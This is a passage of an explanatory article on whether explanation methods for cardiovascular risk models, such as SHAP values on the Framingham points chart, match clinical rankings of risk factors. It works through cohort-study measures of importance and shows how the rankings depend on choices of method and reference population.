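# Do explanations of cardiovascular risk models agree with clinical knowledge about risk factors?

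## Risk scores, explanations and the question of agreement

A cardiovascular risk model estimates the percentage chance that a person will have a heart attack, a stroke or a related event within a set period, usually ten years. It uses a few facts that a clinic can collect in a visit or two, such as age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and diabetes. Doctors use the estimate mainly to decide whom to treat before a first event, for instance with statins, which lower cholesterol.

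In the United States, the 2026 guideline on blood lipids replaced the older Pooled Cohort Equations with a set called PREVENT (Khan and Eaton, *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*). The European Society of Cardiology (ESC, 2025) recommends SCORE2, with a separate version for people aged 70 to 89. NICE's *Cardiovascular disease* (2023), the guideline for England's health service, recommends QRISK3 for people aged 25 to 84. AI tools are being introduced alongside these scores. The British Heart Foundation's *AI technology that predicts heart attacks approved for NHS use* (2026) announces one that predicts heart attack risk up to a decade ahead.

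A patient given only a percentage can't tell where it came from. A post-hoc explanation accounts for a finished model's output using a separate method, and researchers have applied such methods to both simple scoring charts and machine-learning models. They often count it in a method's favour that its explanations pick out the factors clinicians already consider most important. In *Enhancing Framingham Cardiovascular Risk Score Transparency through Logic-Based XAI*, Bezerra, Viana and colleagues (2026) write that their logical explanations reflect "the established clinical hierarchy of risk factors", though any such hierarchy depends on which of several competing measures of importance is used. A model simple enough to work by hand is a useful first example of what such agreement could mean.

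### The Framingham score

The Framingham Heart Study began in 1948 and has followed thousands of people since. D'Agostino, Vasan and colleagues (2008), in *General cardiovascular risk profile for use in primary care*, took 8,491 of its participants, aged 30 to 74 and free of cardiovascular disease at the start, and looked at who fell ill over the next 12 years. There were 1,174 first events, a term that here covers coronary heart disease, stroke, heart failure and peripheral artery disease (narrowed arteries outside the heart and brain, mostly in the legs). For each sex they fitted a Cox regression, a model in which each risk factor multiplies a person's rate of events by some amount. The resulting formula is

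risk = 1 − S^exp(L − M)

L is the sum of the logarithms of age, total cholesterol, HDL cholesterol (the "good" kind) and systolic blood pressure, each multiplied by its weight, plus a fixed amount for smoking and another for diabetes. M is the average value of L, and S is the chance that a person with an average L goes ten years without an event. MSD Manuals' *Cardiovascular Risk Assessment (10-year, Framingham 2008)* gives S as 0.88936 for men and 0.95012 for women, so the ten-year risk at an average L is about 11% for men and 5% for women. The weight on the logarithm of age is 3.06 for men, so a man of 70 has about eight times the event rate of a man of 35 who is otherwise the same. Doubling total cholesterol multiplies the rate by about 2.2, and doubling HDL roughly halves it.

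The score also exists as a chart of whole-number points, which the user adds up and converts to a risk, so doctors don't have to calculate exponentials during an appointment. From here on, "the Framingham score" refers to this chart, not to an older Framingham score that predicts only coronary heart disease. *Associations of specific types of physical activities with 10-year risk* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists the points for every band. The points for age are as follows.

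| Age | Men | Women | Age | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30–34 | 0 | 0 | 55–59 | 10 | 8 |
| 35–39 | 2 | 2 | 60–64 | 11 | 9 |
| 40–44 | 5 | 4 | 65–69 | 12 | 10 |
| 45–49 | 6 | 5 | 70–74 | 14 | 11 |
| 50–54 | 8 | 7 | 75 or more | 15 | 12 |

Cholesterol enters twice, in milligrams per decilitre. The HDL points are the same for both sexes.

| HDL | Points | Total cholesterol | Men | Women |
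|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 35 | 2 | under 160 | 0 | 0 |
| 35–44 | 1 | 160–199 | 1 | 1 |
| 45–49 | 0 | 200–239 | 2 | 3 |
| 50–59 | −1 | 240–279 | 3 | 4 |
| 60 or more | −2 | 280 or more | 4 | 5 |

The points for systolic pressure, in millimetres of mercury, depend on whether the person takes medication for it.

| Systolic pressure | Men, untreated | Men, treated | Women, untreated | Women, treated |
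|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 120 | −2 | 0 | −3 | −1 |
| 120–129 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 130–139 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 140–149 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 150–159 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 160 or more | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

Smoking adds 4 points for a man and 3 for a woman, and diabetes adds 3 for a man and 4 for a woman. The risk chapter of *7th Brazilian Guideline of Arterial Hypertension* (Malachias, Neves and colleagues, 2016) gives the conversion from total points to ten-year percentage risk.

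| Points | Men | Women | Points | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 or less | <1 | <1 | 10 | 9.4 | 6.3 |
| −2 | 1.1 | <1 | 11 | 11.2 | 7.3 |
| −1 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 12 | 13.2 | 8.6 |
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13 | 15.6 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 14 | 18.4 | 11.7 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 15 | 21.6 | 13.7 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 16 | 25.3 | 15.9 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 17 | 29.4 | 18.5 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 18 | >30 | 21.6 |
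| 6 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 19 | >30 | 24.8 |
| 7 | 5.6 | 3.9 | 20 | >30 | 28.5 |
| 8 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 21 or more | >30 | >30 |
| 9 | 7.9 | 5.3 | | | |

The points are added together, but each extra point multiplies a man's risk, raising it by just under a fifth. Going from 0 to 1 point therefore adds 0.3 percentage points to his risk, while going from 14 to 15 adds 3.2. This means that explaining someone's points doesn't automatically explain their percentage risk.

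The third output is the risk category. Bezerra and colleagues classify a risk below 6% as low, from 6% to 20% as moderate, and 20% or more as high. High risk begins at 15 points for men and 18 for women, the same cut-offs as in *Association between Kidney Function and Framingham Global Cardiovascular Disease Risk Score*, a Chinese longitudinal study. These cut-offs are conventions, and other bodies use different ones. Malachias and colleagues classify women as high risk above 10%, which happens at 14 points. In the new American lipid guideline, high risk also starts at 10%, but the risk is calculated with PREVENT and covers a narrower set of events (heart attack and stroke).

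### A man of 70

Bezerra and colleagues illustrate their method with a 70-year-old man who has diabetes and does not currently smoke. His untreated systolic pressure is 170, his total cholesterol is 283 and his HDL is 30. On the chart, he scores 14 points for age, 3 for diabetes, 3 for blood pressure, 4 for total cholesterol and 2 for HDL. His total of 26 points corresponds to a risk above 30% and is 11 points over the high-risk threshold. By comparison, the men among the 10,829 American adults whom Huang and colleagues scored averaged 11.3 points.

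Under the Brazilian guideline, a doctor would not have needed to add up this man's points. Malachias and colleagues place anyone with diabetes directly in the high-risk group and use the score only for people without diabetes or a comparable condition. A doctor following that rule could correctly explain his high risk by saying only "because he has diabetes", while a doctor working from the chart would more likely start with his age. Both would be accurately describing a rule in clinical use, so "clinical knowledge" may not hold a single answer for an explanation to match.

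### What an explanation can tell him

The most common methods are feature attributions, which give each input a number for its share in a prediction. The points on a chart, such as 14 for age and 4 for total cholesterol, can be read this way, but only relative to a patient who scores zero. Zero points for age means being 30 to 34, so the 14 points compare this man with someone in his early thirties. Compared with other men of 70, his age contributes nothing, and his cholesterol and blood pressure account for much of the difference. Any attribution needs a reference patient or group of patients, and the ranking of the inputs can change with that choice.

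An abductive explanation is instead a set of the patient's values that guarantees the output whatever the other values are, with no member that can be removed without breaking the guarantee. For this man, Bezerra and colleagues find the set to be age, systolic pressure and diabetes. If those three values stay the same and all the others are as favourable as the chart allows, the total is still 18 points, which is high risk for both men and women. His total cholesterol is not in the set, although it adds more points than his diabetes does. The set is also unordered, so it does not show whether age matters more than diabetes.

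If he asks what would have to be different, he wants a counterfactual explanation, a set of changes to his values that would change the output. To leave the high-risk category, he must lose 12 points. He cannot get younger, and we assume his diabetes is permanent. Total cholesterol below 160 would remove 4 points, HDL of 60 or more another 4, and an untreated systolic pressure below 120 another 5. Together these changes would bring him to 13 points and a risk of 15.6%, so a counterfactual exists, though it is demanding. But a man starting from 170 would very probably need tablets to reach that blood pressure, and the chart gives a treated pressure below 120 two more points than an untreated one. His total would then be 15, which is still high risk.

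No sensible doctor would conclude from this counterfactual that the patient should skip his tablets. The chart probably adds points for medication because people who take it tend to have a history of high blood pressure. The counterfactual correctly describes how the chart assigns points, but it would be a serious mistake to read it as a description of what treatment does to arteries.

### Three questions in one claim

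A paper's claim that its explanations agree with clinical knowledge can mean at least three different things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

One concerns the explanation and the model. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model does, and checking this requires no data on patients or clinical knowledge. The tablets counterfactual is perfectly faithful to the Framingham chart, and because the model is so small, we can confirm this with arithmetic. Faithfulness can be hard to establish for a large machine-learned model.

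Whether the model is right about patients is a separate question, and answering it requires comparing its predictions with who went on to have a heart attack. A standard measure is the C-index, the probability that, of two people, the model gives the higher risk to the one who has the event first; a coin toss would score 0.5. D'Agostino and colleagues report 0.763 for men and 0.793 for women, which is good but still leaves many pairs in the wrong order. A model can also rank people well but get the percentages wrong, particularly in a population unlike the one it was developed in. SCORE2 is based on European data, and the ESC (2026) is helping to recalibrate it for Latin America and the Caribbean. NICE warns that risk tools may underestimate risk in some groups, including people with severe mental illness, people treated for HIV and people who have recently stopped smoking. Tang and Gao (2026)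 say in *Seeing the invisible* that current equations miss many events in people classed as low risk. An explanation can accurately describe how a model reached a prediction even when the prediction is wrong. Even a model that predicts well may mislead about what would happen if someone intervened, as the example of the tablets showed.

The last question is whether the explanation is plausible, meaning that it looks right to a knowledgeable person, whether or not it is faithful. This is by far the easiest of the three to check, because a clinician, or an author who knows roughly what clinicians think, only has to read a list of factors.

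An explanation can agree with clinical knowledge and still misdescribe the model. In a hypothetical case, a hospital trains a model on its own records, and the model comes to depend on a single entry, the number of times staff measured the patient's blood pressure in the past year. Staff measure older and sicker patients more often, so the count predicts heart attacks quite well. The hospital then adds an explanation method that can mention only age, blood pressure and cholesterol. Its report ranks age first and systolic pressure second, which satisfies the cardiologist who reads it. The explanation is plausible and the model predicts well for these patients, but the explanation is unfaithful, because changing a patient's recorded age would not change the model's output. The same model would be useless in a clinic that measures everybody once a month, and the cardiologist could not have learned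 this from the report. A faithful method would have identified the number of measurements, and the cardiologist would reasonably have objected.

The Framingham score gives a further reason not to rely on plausibility. The chart for each sex has seven inputs, all of them already recognised as risk factors. A method that ranked the seven at random would still return a list of recognised risk factors, and would put age first one time in seven.

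## What clinical research says about which factors matter most

Readers need a ranking from clinical research to judge whether an explanation ranks risk factors correctly. Cohort studies, which record people's risk factors and then track who becomes ill, provide several. These rankings differ because a factor's importance can mean how strongly it is linked with disease, how much it improves prediction, how many cases it accounts for, or how much patients benefit from treating it.

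### Four measures of importance

Researchers traditionally measure a factor's link with disease using the hazard ratio. A hazard ratio of 2 for smoking means smokers have events at twice the rate of non-smokers who are otherwise alike. For a continuous factor such as blood pressure, researchers compare people whose values differ by a fixed amount, often one standard deviation (a measure of how widely a value varies between people). The points on the Framingham chart are hazard ratios in another form, and a male smoker's 4 points roughly double his risk.

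The gain in C-index measures how much better a model ranks people by risk when it includes the factor. A factor can have a high hazard ratio and a tiny gain, either because few people have it or because the other inputs already contain most of the same information.

The population attributable fraction is the share of cases that would not have occurred without the factor. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Age- and sex-specific attributable impact of modifiable risk factors*, calculate it as

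p(HR − 1) / (p(HR − 1) + 1)

where p is the share of people who have the factor and HR is its hazard ratio. A factor that doubles the rate of disease accounts for 9% of cases if a tenth of people have it, and 33% if half of them do. The data in *Graphical comparisons of relative disease burden across multiple risk factors* include a real pair of this kind. Smoking and lack of physical activity have almost equal odds ratios (a close relative of the hazard ratio), at 1.67 and 1.65. But 84% of the comparison group were inactive and only 22% smoked, so inactivity has an attributable fraction of 36% and smoking 12%.

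The absolute risk reduction, the number of percentage points by which treatment lowers risk, depends heavily on a person's starting risk. A drug that cuts risk by a fifth lowers it by 4 points for someone who starts at 20%, but by only 1 point for someone who starts at 5%. Dividing 100 by the reduction in points gives the number of people a doctor must treat to prevent one event.

### One cohort, several orders

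Pencina, Navar and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Importance of Major Risk Factors for Coronary Heart Disease*, calculated all of these measures for the same people. They pooled four American cohorts, with 22,626 participants aged 45 to 84 who had no cardiovascular disease at the start. Over ten years of follow-up, 2,114 had a coronary event, meaning a heart attack, a death from coronary disease, or angina and similar chest pain. The model contained age, sex, race, systolic blood pressure, smoking, diabetes and non-HDL cholesterol (total cholesterol minus HDL cholesterol). For people on blood pressure or cholesterol drugs, the researchers used an estimate of the untreated value.

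The table below gives their results for the four modifiable factors, with each factor's rank in brackets. The second row is recalculated from their figures to put smoking and diabetes on the same scale as the other two.

| Measure | Systolic pressure | Non-HDL cholesterol | Smoking | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted hazard ratio, as published | 1.33 (3rd) | 1.18 (4th) | 2.07 (1st) | 1.84 (2nd) |
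| Adjusted hazard ratio, all per standard deviation | 1.33 (1st) | 1.18 (4th) | 1.29 (2nd) | 1.22 (3rd) |
| C-index with this factor alone | 0.639 (1st) | 0.560 (2nd) | 0.530 (4th) | 0.559 (3rd) |
| Gain in C-index when added last | 0.013 (1st) | 0.004 (4th) | 0.012 (2nd) | 0.009 (3rd) |
| Population attributable fraction | 28.0% (1st) | 17.0% (2nd) | 9.8% (3rd) | 9.6% (4th) |
| Absolute risk reduction from treatment | 3.7 points (1st) | 2.7 points (2nd) | not estimated | not estimated |

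Smoking has the highest published hazard ratio of the four (2.07 in the paper's table, 2.01 in its text). But only 15% of the cohort smoked, so smoking accounts for about a tenth of the cases, almost the same share as diabetes.

The published hazard ratios use different scales, though. Those for smoking and diabetes compare people with and without the factor, while those for systolic blood pressure and cholesterol compare people 28 mm Hg and 40 mg/dL apart. By these ratios, smoking is equivalent to about 71 mm Hg of extra systolic pressure, so either factor could rank first depending on the unit chosen for blood pressure. When all four ratios are expressed per standard deviation, blood pressure moves to the top and the order matches that for the gain in C-index. Scaling by standard deviation is also a convention, and it makes a yes/no factor look weaker when few people have it.

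It is easy to mistake the increase in risk per unit of a risk factor for the difference between people with and without that factor. In the study, the risk of an event was 18% higher for each extra 40 mg/dL of non-HDL cholesterol. The American College of Cardiology's commentary on the study, *Reporting the Clinical Value of Cardiovascular Risk Factors*, instead describes people with raised non-HDL cholesterol as 18% more likely to have an event than people without it.

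Cholesterol also ranks differently on the two measures. It adds almost nothing to prediction once the other factors are in the model, but it has the second-largest attributable fraction. About three quarters of the cohort had non-HDL cholesterol of 130 mg/dL or more, the level Pencina and colleagues counted as high, and a factor that most people share does little to distinguish those at higher risk from those at lower risk. If everyone had the same high cholesterol, it would add nothing to the C-index, even if it caused half of all heart attacks.

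The researchers took the treatment effects in the last row of the table from randomised trials. Each 10 mm Hg reduction in systolic pressure cuts coronary risk by 21%, and each 38.7 mg/dL reduction in LDL ("bad") cholesterol cuts it by 25%. Bringing everyone's systolic pressure below 130 would lower the average ten-year risk from 10.7% to 7.0%, preventing one event for every 27 people treated. A moderate statin dose that lowers LDL by 30% would lower the risk to 8.0%, preventing one event for every 37 people treated. A high dose that lowers LDL by 50% would lower the risk by 4.1 percentage points, more than the blood pressure treatment would. The ranking by treatment benefit therefore depends partly on how intensively doctors treat each factor. These figures assume that everyone reaches the target and stays on treatment for ten years, which is optimistic.

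Regeneron and Sanofi, which jointly developed a cholesterol-lowering drug, funded the study and employed three of its authors. According to the paper, the companies had no say in the analysis or the decision to publish. Readers may still want to consider these ties when judging the paper's argument that predictive measures understate cholesterol's importance, although the arithmetic behind that argument is sound.

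### Order of entry

Age matters far more than any of the four modifiable factors. With only age, sex and race, the model reaches a C-index of 0.685, compared with 0.734 for the full model. Chance performance is 0.5, so these three factors provide 79% of the full model's improvement over chance. Pencina and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other performance measures and got between 63% and 80%. They attribute the remaining 20% to 37% to the modifiable factors.

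That division depends on entering age, sex and race into the model first. In the same table, a model with only the four modifiable factors has a C-index of 0.670, or 73% of the possible improvement. The two shares add up to far more than 100% because the groups overlap. For example, average systolic pressure in the cohort rises from 119 mmHg at ages 45 to 54 to 139 mmHg at ages 75 to 84, so age and blood pressure each carry some information about the other. Whichever group enters the model first gets the credit for the information they share. Averaging what each group adds when it enters first and when it enters second gives 53% to age, sex and race and 47% to the modifiable factors. SHAP values use the same kind of averaging for individual predictions.

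The size of the starting model matters for the same reason. *Use of Repeated Blood Pressure and Cholesterol Measurements to Improve Cardiovascular Disease* (Paige, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) pooled 38 cohorts with 191,445 adults and 21,170 cardiovascular events. The starting model had only age, sex, smoking and diabetes, and its C-index was 0.633. Measurements were then added one at a time. Systolic pressure raised the C-index by 0.020, HDL cholesterol by 0.010 and total cholesterol by 0.007. The gain for blood pressure is larger than the 0.013 in the American cohorts, probably in part because the model had no cholesterol measurements yet. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since Paige and colleagues also counted strokes and predicted risk over five years.

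Their results also show that a noisy measurement makes a factor look less important than it is. Systolic pressure varied more within the same person over time than either cholesterol measurement did. When they replaced a single reading with the average of all earlier readings, the hazard ratio for systolic pressure rose from 1.35 to 1.40, while the one for total cholesterol rose from 1.19 to 1.21. In the same averaged model, diabetes has a hazard ratio of 1.90 and smoking 1.73, the reverse of their order in the American cohorts. Each extra year of age multiplies the rate by 1.08, so a ten-year difference in age more than doubles it.

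### Age and cut-offs

Pencina and colleagues also ran their analysis separately for four age groups. The table shows each group's average ten-year risk, the four attributable fractions, and the reductions in risk from treating blood pressure and from a moderate statin dose.

| Age | Average risk | Blood pressure | Cholesterol | Smoking | Diabetes | Treating blood pressure | Statin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
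| 45–54 | 4.3% | 34.4% | 32.8% | 17.5% | 11.9% | 1.1 points | 1.1 points |
| 55–64 | 7.8% | 23.6% | 18.8% | 17.9% | 14.9% | 2.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 65–74 | 14.5% | 28.0% | 16.3% | 7.5% | 8.2% | 5.4 points | 3.7 points |
| 75–84 | 24.5% | 18.1% | 8.7% | 1.5% | 4.8% | 10.3 points | 5.9 points |

Smoking drops from third place to last after 65. Fewer of the older participants smoked, and the hazard ratio for smoking was 2.47 at ages 55 to 64 and 1.38 in the oldest group. The estimates for single age groups are rough, however. In the oldest group, the confidence interval runs from 0.93 to 2.03, which includes 1, or no effect.

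The attributable fractions mostly shrink with age, while the benefit of treating blood pressure grows about ninefold. Each factor multiplies risk by less in older people, but their starting risk is so much higher that the same proportional reduction prevents more events. A doctor could therefore correctly tell a 50-year-old woman that her blood pressure matters more now than it would at 80, even though treating it would do more good at 80. Risk is also harder to predict in older people, with the C-index falling from 0.75 in the youngest group to 0.62 in the oldest.

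Attributable fractions for continuous factors also depend on the cut-off. The 28% for blood pressure is the share of cases that would not have happened if everyone's systolic pressure had always stayed below 130. With a cut-off of 125 the fraction is 29.9%, and with 142 it is 21.8%. Across all the cut-offs the researchers tried, the fractions for blood pressure and cholesterol changed as much as fourfold, which is more than the threefold gap between blood pressure and smoking in the main results. Diabetes and smoking don't require the analyst to choose such a cut-off, so a ranking of all four factors compares two fractions that depend on that choice with two that are closer to fixed. The smoking fraction still depends on how former smokers are classified, and the researchers counted them as non-smokers.

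The attributable fraction also describes never having had the risk factor, which is different from having it treated. Pencina and colleagues point out that someone whose tablets bring their blood pressure down to 130 does not have the same long-term risk as someone whose pressure was never higher.

### Newer and larger studies

Several later studies rank risk factors by attributable fraction in much larger populations. *Global Impact of Modifiable Risk Factors on Cardiovascular Disease and Mortality* (Magnussen, Ojeda and colleagues, 2023) pooled data on 1.5 million people from 112 cohorts in 34 countries. Lee and colleagues followed 6.2 million Korean adults for a median of 13 years. *Ranking age-specific modifiable risk factors for cardiovascular disease and mortality* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied 14 factors in 226,759 UK Biobank volunteers, and averaged each factor's attributable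 fraction over every possible order of entering the factors. The most recent study, *Effect of modifiable risk factors on cardiovascular and cancer mortality* (Ghasempour Moghaddam, Großmann and colleagues, 2026), covered 798,867 adults from Europe, Asia and North Africa.

| Population | Outcome | Factors in order of attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 34 countries, women | Cardiovascular disease | Blood pressure 29%, non-HDL cholesterol 15%, diabetes 15%, body-mass index 8%, smoking 7% |
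| 34 countries, men | Cardiovascular disease | Blood pressure 22%, non-HDL cholesterol 17%, smoking 11%, diabetes 10%, body-mass index 8% |
| Korea | Heart attack, ischaemic stroke or cardiovascular death | Blood pressure, smoking, non-HDL cholesterol, diabetes, obesity |
| UK Biobank, all ages | Coronary disease, stroke or heart failure | Hypertension 14%, abdominal obesity 10%, low income 6%, smoking 5%, weak grip 3% |
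| UK Biobank, under 50 | Coronary disease, stroke or heart failure | Abdominal obesity 12%, hypertension 10%, non-HDL cholesterol 8% |
| Europe, Asia and North Africa | Cardiovascular death | Blood pressure and diabetes highest |

Blood pressure ranks first in every row except one, where its confidence interval overlaps with that of abdominal obesity. The order of the other factors varies. Smoking ranks second in Korea, where 45% of the men but only 4% of the women smoked, and it accounts for 29% of events among Korean men under 50. Among women worldwide, it ranks last. Diabetes ranks higher when the outcome is death. Its fraction in the UK Biobank is below 3% because only 5% of the volunteers had diabetes, although it was among the factors most strongly linked to disease.

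The ranking also depends on which factors are considered. Low income ranks third in the UK Biobank, but it is not an input to the Framingham score, so a faithful explanation of that score could not include it. A factor can also appear less important when the model includes conditions it causes. Magnussen and colleagues note that obesity may act partly by raising blood pressure and causing diabetes. If so, a model containing all three attributes that part of obesity's effect to blood pressure and diabetes.

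Adding the fractions together also overstates the factors' combined effect, because many people have two or more of the factors, and removing any one of them might have been enough to prevent their illness. For women worldwide, the five separate fractions add up to 74%, but removing all five factors together would prevent only 57% of cases. The averaging method in the UK Biobank study avoids this double counting, which is one reason its figures are lower.

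Risk factors can also be ranked by years of life. *Global Effect of Cardiovascular Risk Factors on Lifetime Estimates* (2025), from the same international consortium as the 34-country study, covers two million people. Controlling high blood pressure between ages 55 and 60 was associated with the largest gain in years free of cardiovascular disease, and quitting smoking at that age with the largest gain in years of life. Smoking ranks higher when all deaths are counted because it also causes cancer and lung disease. These results compare groups of people, and those who quit smoking may differ from those who don't in other ways that affect survival.

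The newer work therefore strengthens the case for ranking blood pressure first among the modifiable factors, but it does not support a single order for the rest.

### What a prediction model could reproduce

Developers train and select prediction models to separate people who will have an event from people who won't, so a model could be expected to rank risk factors by how much they improve prediction. For patients like those in the American cohorts, a faithful explanation should put age well ahead of everything else and blood pressure first among the modifiable factors, with non-HDL cholesterol near the bottom. This is still a loose expectation, because the gains in C-index for blood pressure and smoking differ by only 0.001, and when two inputs carry overlapping information, a model can rely on either one with little loss of accuracy. Faithful explanations of two equally good models could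 therefore rank the factors differently.

The weights of a Cox model, such as the one behind the Framingham score, also give adjusted hazard ratios. An explanation of the model could match the hazard ratios from cohort research, as long as both use the same units.

There is no reason to expect a risk model's explanations to match attributable fractions. To calculate an attributable fraction, a researcher has to choose a cut-off, know how many people in the population are above it, and assume that the factor causes the events it predicts. An ordinary risk model includes none of these. There is even less reason to expect explanations to match the benefit of treatment, which depends on trial results that are not in the model. Pencina and colleagues had to add such results from outside the model, and other researchers can use them to test explanations. The commentary from the American College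 of Cardiology illustrates the difference between predicting and reducing risk with a house in the path of a storm, where location is the best predictor of damage but the owner can only board up the windows.

Attributable fractions give a cardiologist good evidence for ranking cholesterol as the second most important modifiable factor, but a faithful explanation of a model that ranks it last can be equally consistent with cohort research. The cardiologist would probably approve of an explanation that ranked cholesterol second for a model trained on similar patients, but the developers would have a reason to check whether the explanation was faithful and what the model was using cholesterol for.

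## What a SHAP ranking measures

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known feature attribution method. SHAP adapts a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction for a group of reference patients. The choice of reference patients strongly affects whether the resulting ranking matches any of the measures used in cohort research.

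### Sharing out a prediction

On the Framingham chart, a man aged 50 to 54 who smokes and has diabetes has 15 points and a risk of 21.6% if his cholesterol, HDL and blood pressure all score zero. Without smoking and diabetes he would have 8 points and a risk of 6.7%, so the two factors together account for 14.9 percentage points.

How we divide those 14.9 points between smoking and diabetes depends on which we add first. If we add smoking first, his risk rises by 6.5 points, from 6.7% to 13.2%. If we add diabetes first, his risk rises to 11.2%, and smoking then adds 10.4 points. We have no reason to prefer either order, so Shapley's rule averages each factor's contribution over both. Smoking gets 8.45 points and diabetes 6.45, which add up to 14.9.

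With more inputs there are more orders, and the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the SHAP value of input i, and n is the number of inputs. The sum runs over every set S of inputs that could be revealed before i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The term v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S have the patient's values and the rest vary as they do among the reference patients, who make up the background distribution. The second bracket is the change in this average when input i is also revealed.

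The first bracket is the weight of S, which is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. Seven inputs have 5,040 possible orders, but each input has only 64 possible sets S. The empty set has a weight of 1/7, because each input comes first in a seventh of the orders. Each of the six sets with one member has a weight of 1/42.

When no input is revealed, v is the average prediction for the background, known as the baseline, and when all are revealed, it is the prediction for the patient. The SHAP values therefore add up to the difference between the two.

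Lundberg and Lee prove that only one attribution satisfies three conditions. The values must add up to the prediction, a missing input must get zero, and an input's credit must not fall when the model changes so that the input contributes more. Authors often cite this proof as a reason to trust SHAP, but it shows that the attribution is unique only for a given choice of v. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show that researchers have defined v in many ways, with very different results, and conclude that the uniqueness proof loses its meaning. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which applies the same mathematics to database queries, also treats the Shapley value as a family of measures, one for each choice of v.

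### The man of 70 again

The formula becomes very simple for an additive model, in which each input contributes its own term whatever the others are:

f(x) = b + g₁(x₁) + … + gₙ(xₙ)

Revealing input i replaces the background average of its term with the patient's own term. If the inputs vary independently, this changes the output by the same amount for every set S. The weights add up to 1, so

φᵢ = gᵢ(xᵢ) − average of gᵢ

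In a linear model, the SHAP value of feature i is wᵢ(xᵢ − average of xᵢ), where wᵢ is the feature's coefficient, xᵢ is the patient's value, and the average is taken over the background data.

The points on the men's Framingham chart are additive. A treated blood pressure always scores two points more than the same pressure untreated, so medication can count as a separate input worth two points. The women's chart is very nearly additive, but the gap between treated and untreated scores is three points at a systolic pressure of 140 to 149.

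This makes it easy to calculate SHAP values for the 70-year-old man with diabetes in Bezerra and colleagues' paper, who has 26 points. The paper does not use SHAP, and the values here are calculated from the chart. Suppose first that every combination of bands on the men's chart is equally likely in the background. (The chart has ten age bands and five blood pressure bands, since 140–149 and 150–159 score the same for men.) The average age score is then 8.3, so his 14 points for age give a SHAP value of +5.7. The table also shows three other backgrounds: a single man who scores zero on everything, men aged 70 to 74, and men aged 70 to 74 of whom a tenth have diabetes instead of half.

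| Input | Zero-point man | All combinations | Aged 70–74 | Aged 70–74, a tenth with diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 15.6 | 21.3 | 20.1 |
| Age | +14 | +5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Systolic pressure | +3 | +2.2 | +2.2 | +2.2 |
| HDL cholesterol | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Total cholesterol | +4 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Diabetes | +3 | +1.5 | +1.5 | +2.7 |
| No treatment | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Not smoking | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
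| Total | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 |

Each column is a correct explanation for the same patient and the same chart, but age ranks first in the first two columns, blood pressure in the third and diabetes in the fourth. Among the modifiable factors, total cholesterol ranks first in the first column and ties for second in the next two. An author could put any of these factors at the top by choosing a suitable background, and the choice would be defensible.

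Some backgrounds suit a given purpose better than others. A doctor deciding what to discuss with this man would probably learn more from comparing him with other men of his age, since he can't change his age. A researcher checking whether the score depends mainly on age needs a background in which age varies. The artificial population in the second column represents real patients poorly, because half the men in it smoke and half have diabetes. Its baseline of 15.6 points is well above the average of 11.3 for American men in the survey mentioned earlier.

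Negative values also depend on the background. The man gets −2 for not smoking because smokers in the background raise the average. In a background of non-smokers he would get zero, and there would be no reason to mention smoking in a report of his risk factors.

### From one patient to a ranking

Researchers usually rank inputs for a whole population by each input's average absolute SHAP value over many patients. In a linear model, this equals the size of the input's coefficient times the average distance of patients' values from the input's mean. A global ranking therefore depends on both how strongly a factor affects the output and how much that factor varies in the data.

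For a yes/no factor worth w points, which a share p of people have, global importance (the mean absolute SHAP value) is 2p(1 − p)w. Smoking is worth 4 points on the men's chart. In a population where 15% smoke, as in the American cohorts of Pencina and colleagues, its global importance is 1.0 point. Where 45% smoke, as among the Korean men studied by Lee and colleagues, it nearly doubles to 2.0, although the chart still adds 4 points for each smoker.

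A global SHAP ranking is close to one of the measures from cohort research, the hazard ratio per standard deviation, because both depend on how widely a risk factor varies. We can calculate average absolute SHAP values from the hazard ratios in the American cohorts, using the logarithmic scale of a Cox model and assuming roughly bell-shaped distributions for blood pressure and cholesterol. The averages are about 0.23 for systolic pressure, 0.19 for smoking, and 0.13 for both diabetes and non-HDL cholesterol. Blood pressure and smoking rank first and second, as they do by hazard ratio per standard deviation, and diabetes and non-HDL cholesterol tie.

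However, SHAP measures distance from the average patient, not from a healthy level. This is another reason not to expect a SHAP ranking to match a ranking by attributable fraction, which puts cholesterol second in the same cohorts.

Averaging over all patients can also hide a factor that matters only for some. For this reason, Yan, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies*, ran SHAP separately on 6,928 low-risk and 2,362 high-risk patients. Their model predicted falls, but the same problem applies to models of heart disease. Within the low-risk group, they found that some factors, including stroke and antipsychotic drugs, had attributions in opposite directions for patients under and over 65, which a single ranking for the whole population would not have shown.

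### Inputs that carry the same information

The calculations so far let each input vary independently of the others, but real inputs are related. Systolic pressure (the higher of the two readings) rises and falls with diastolic pressure (the lower one), and LDL cholesterol is part of total cholesterol. The two common ways to calculate v for related inputs can give quite different answers.

Interventional SHAP fixes the revealed inputs at the patient's values and draws the others from reference patients, regardless of the revealed values. Conditional SHAP, also called observational SHAP, draws them only from reference patients who resemble the patient on the revealed inputs.

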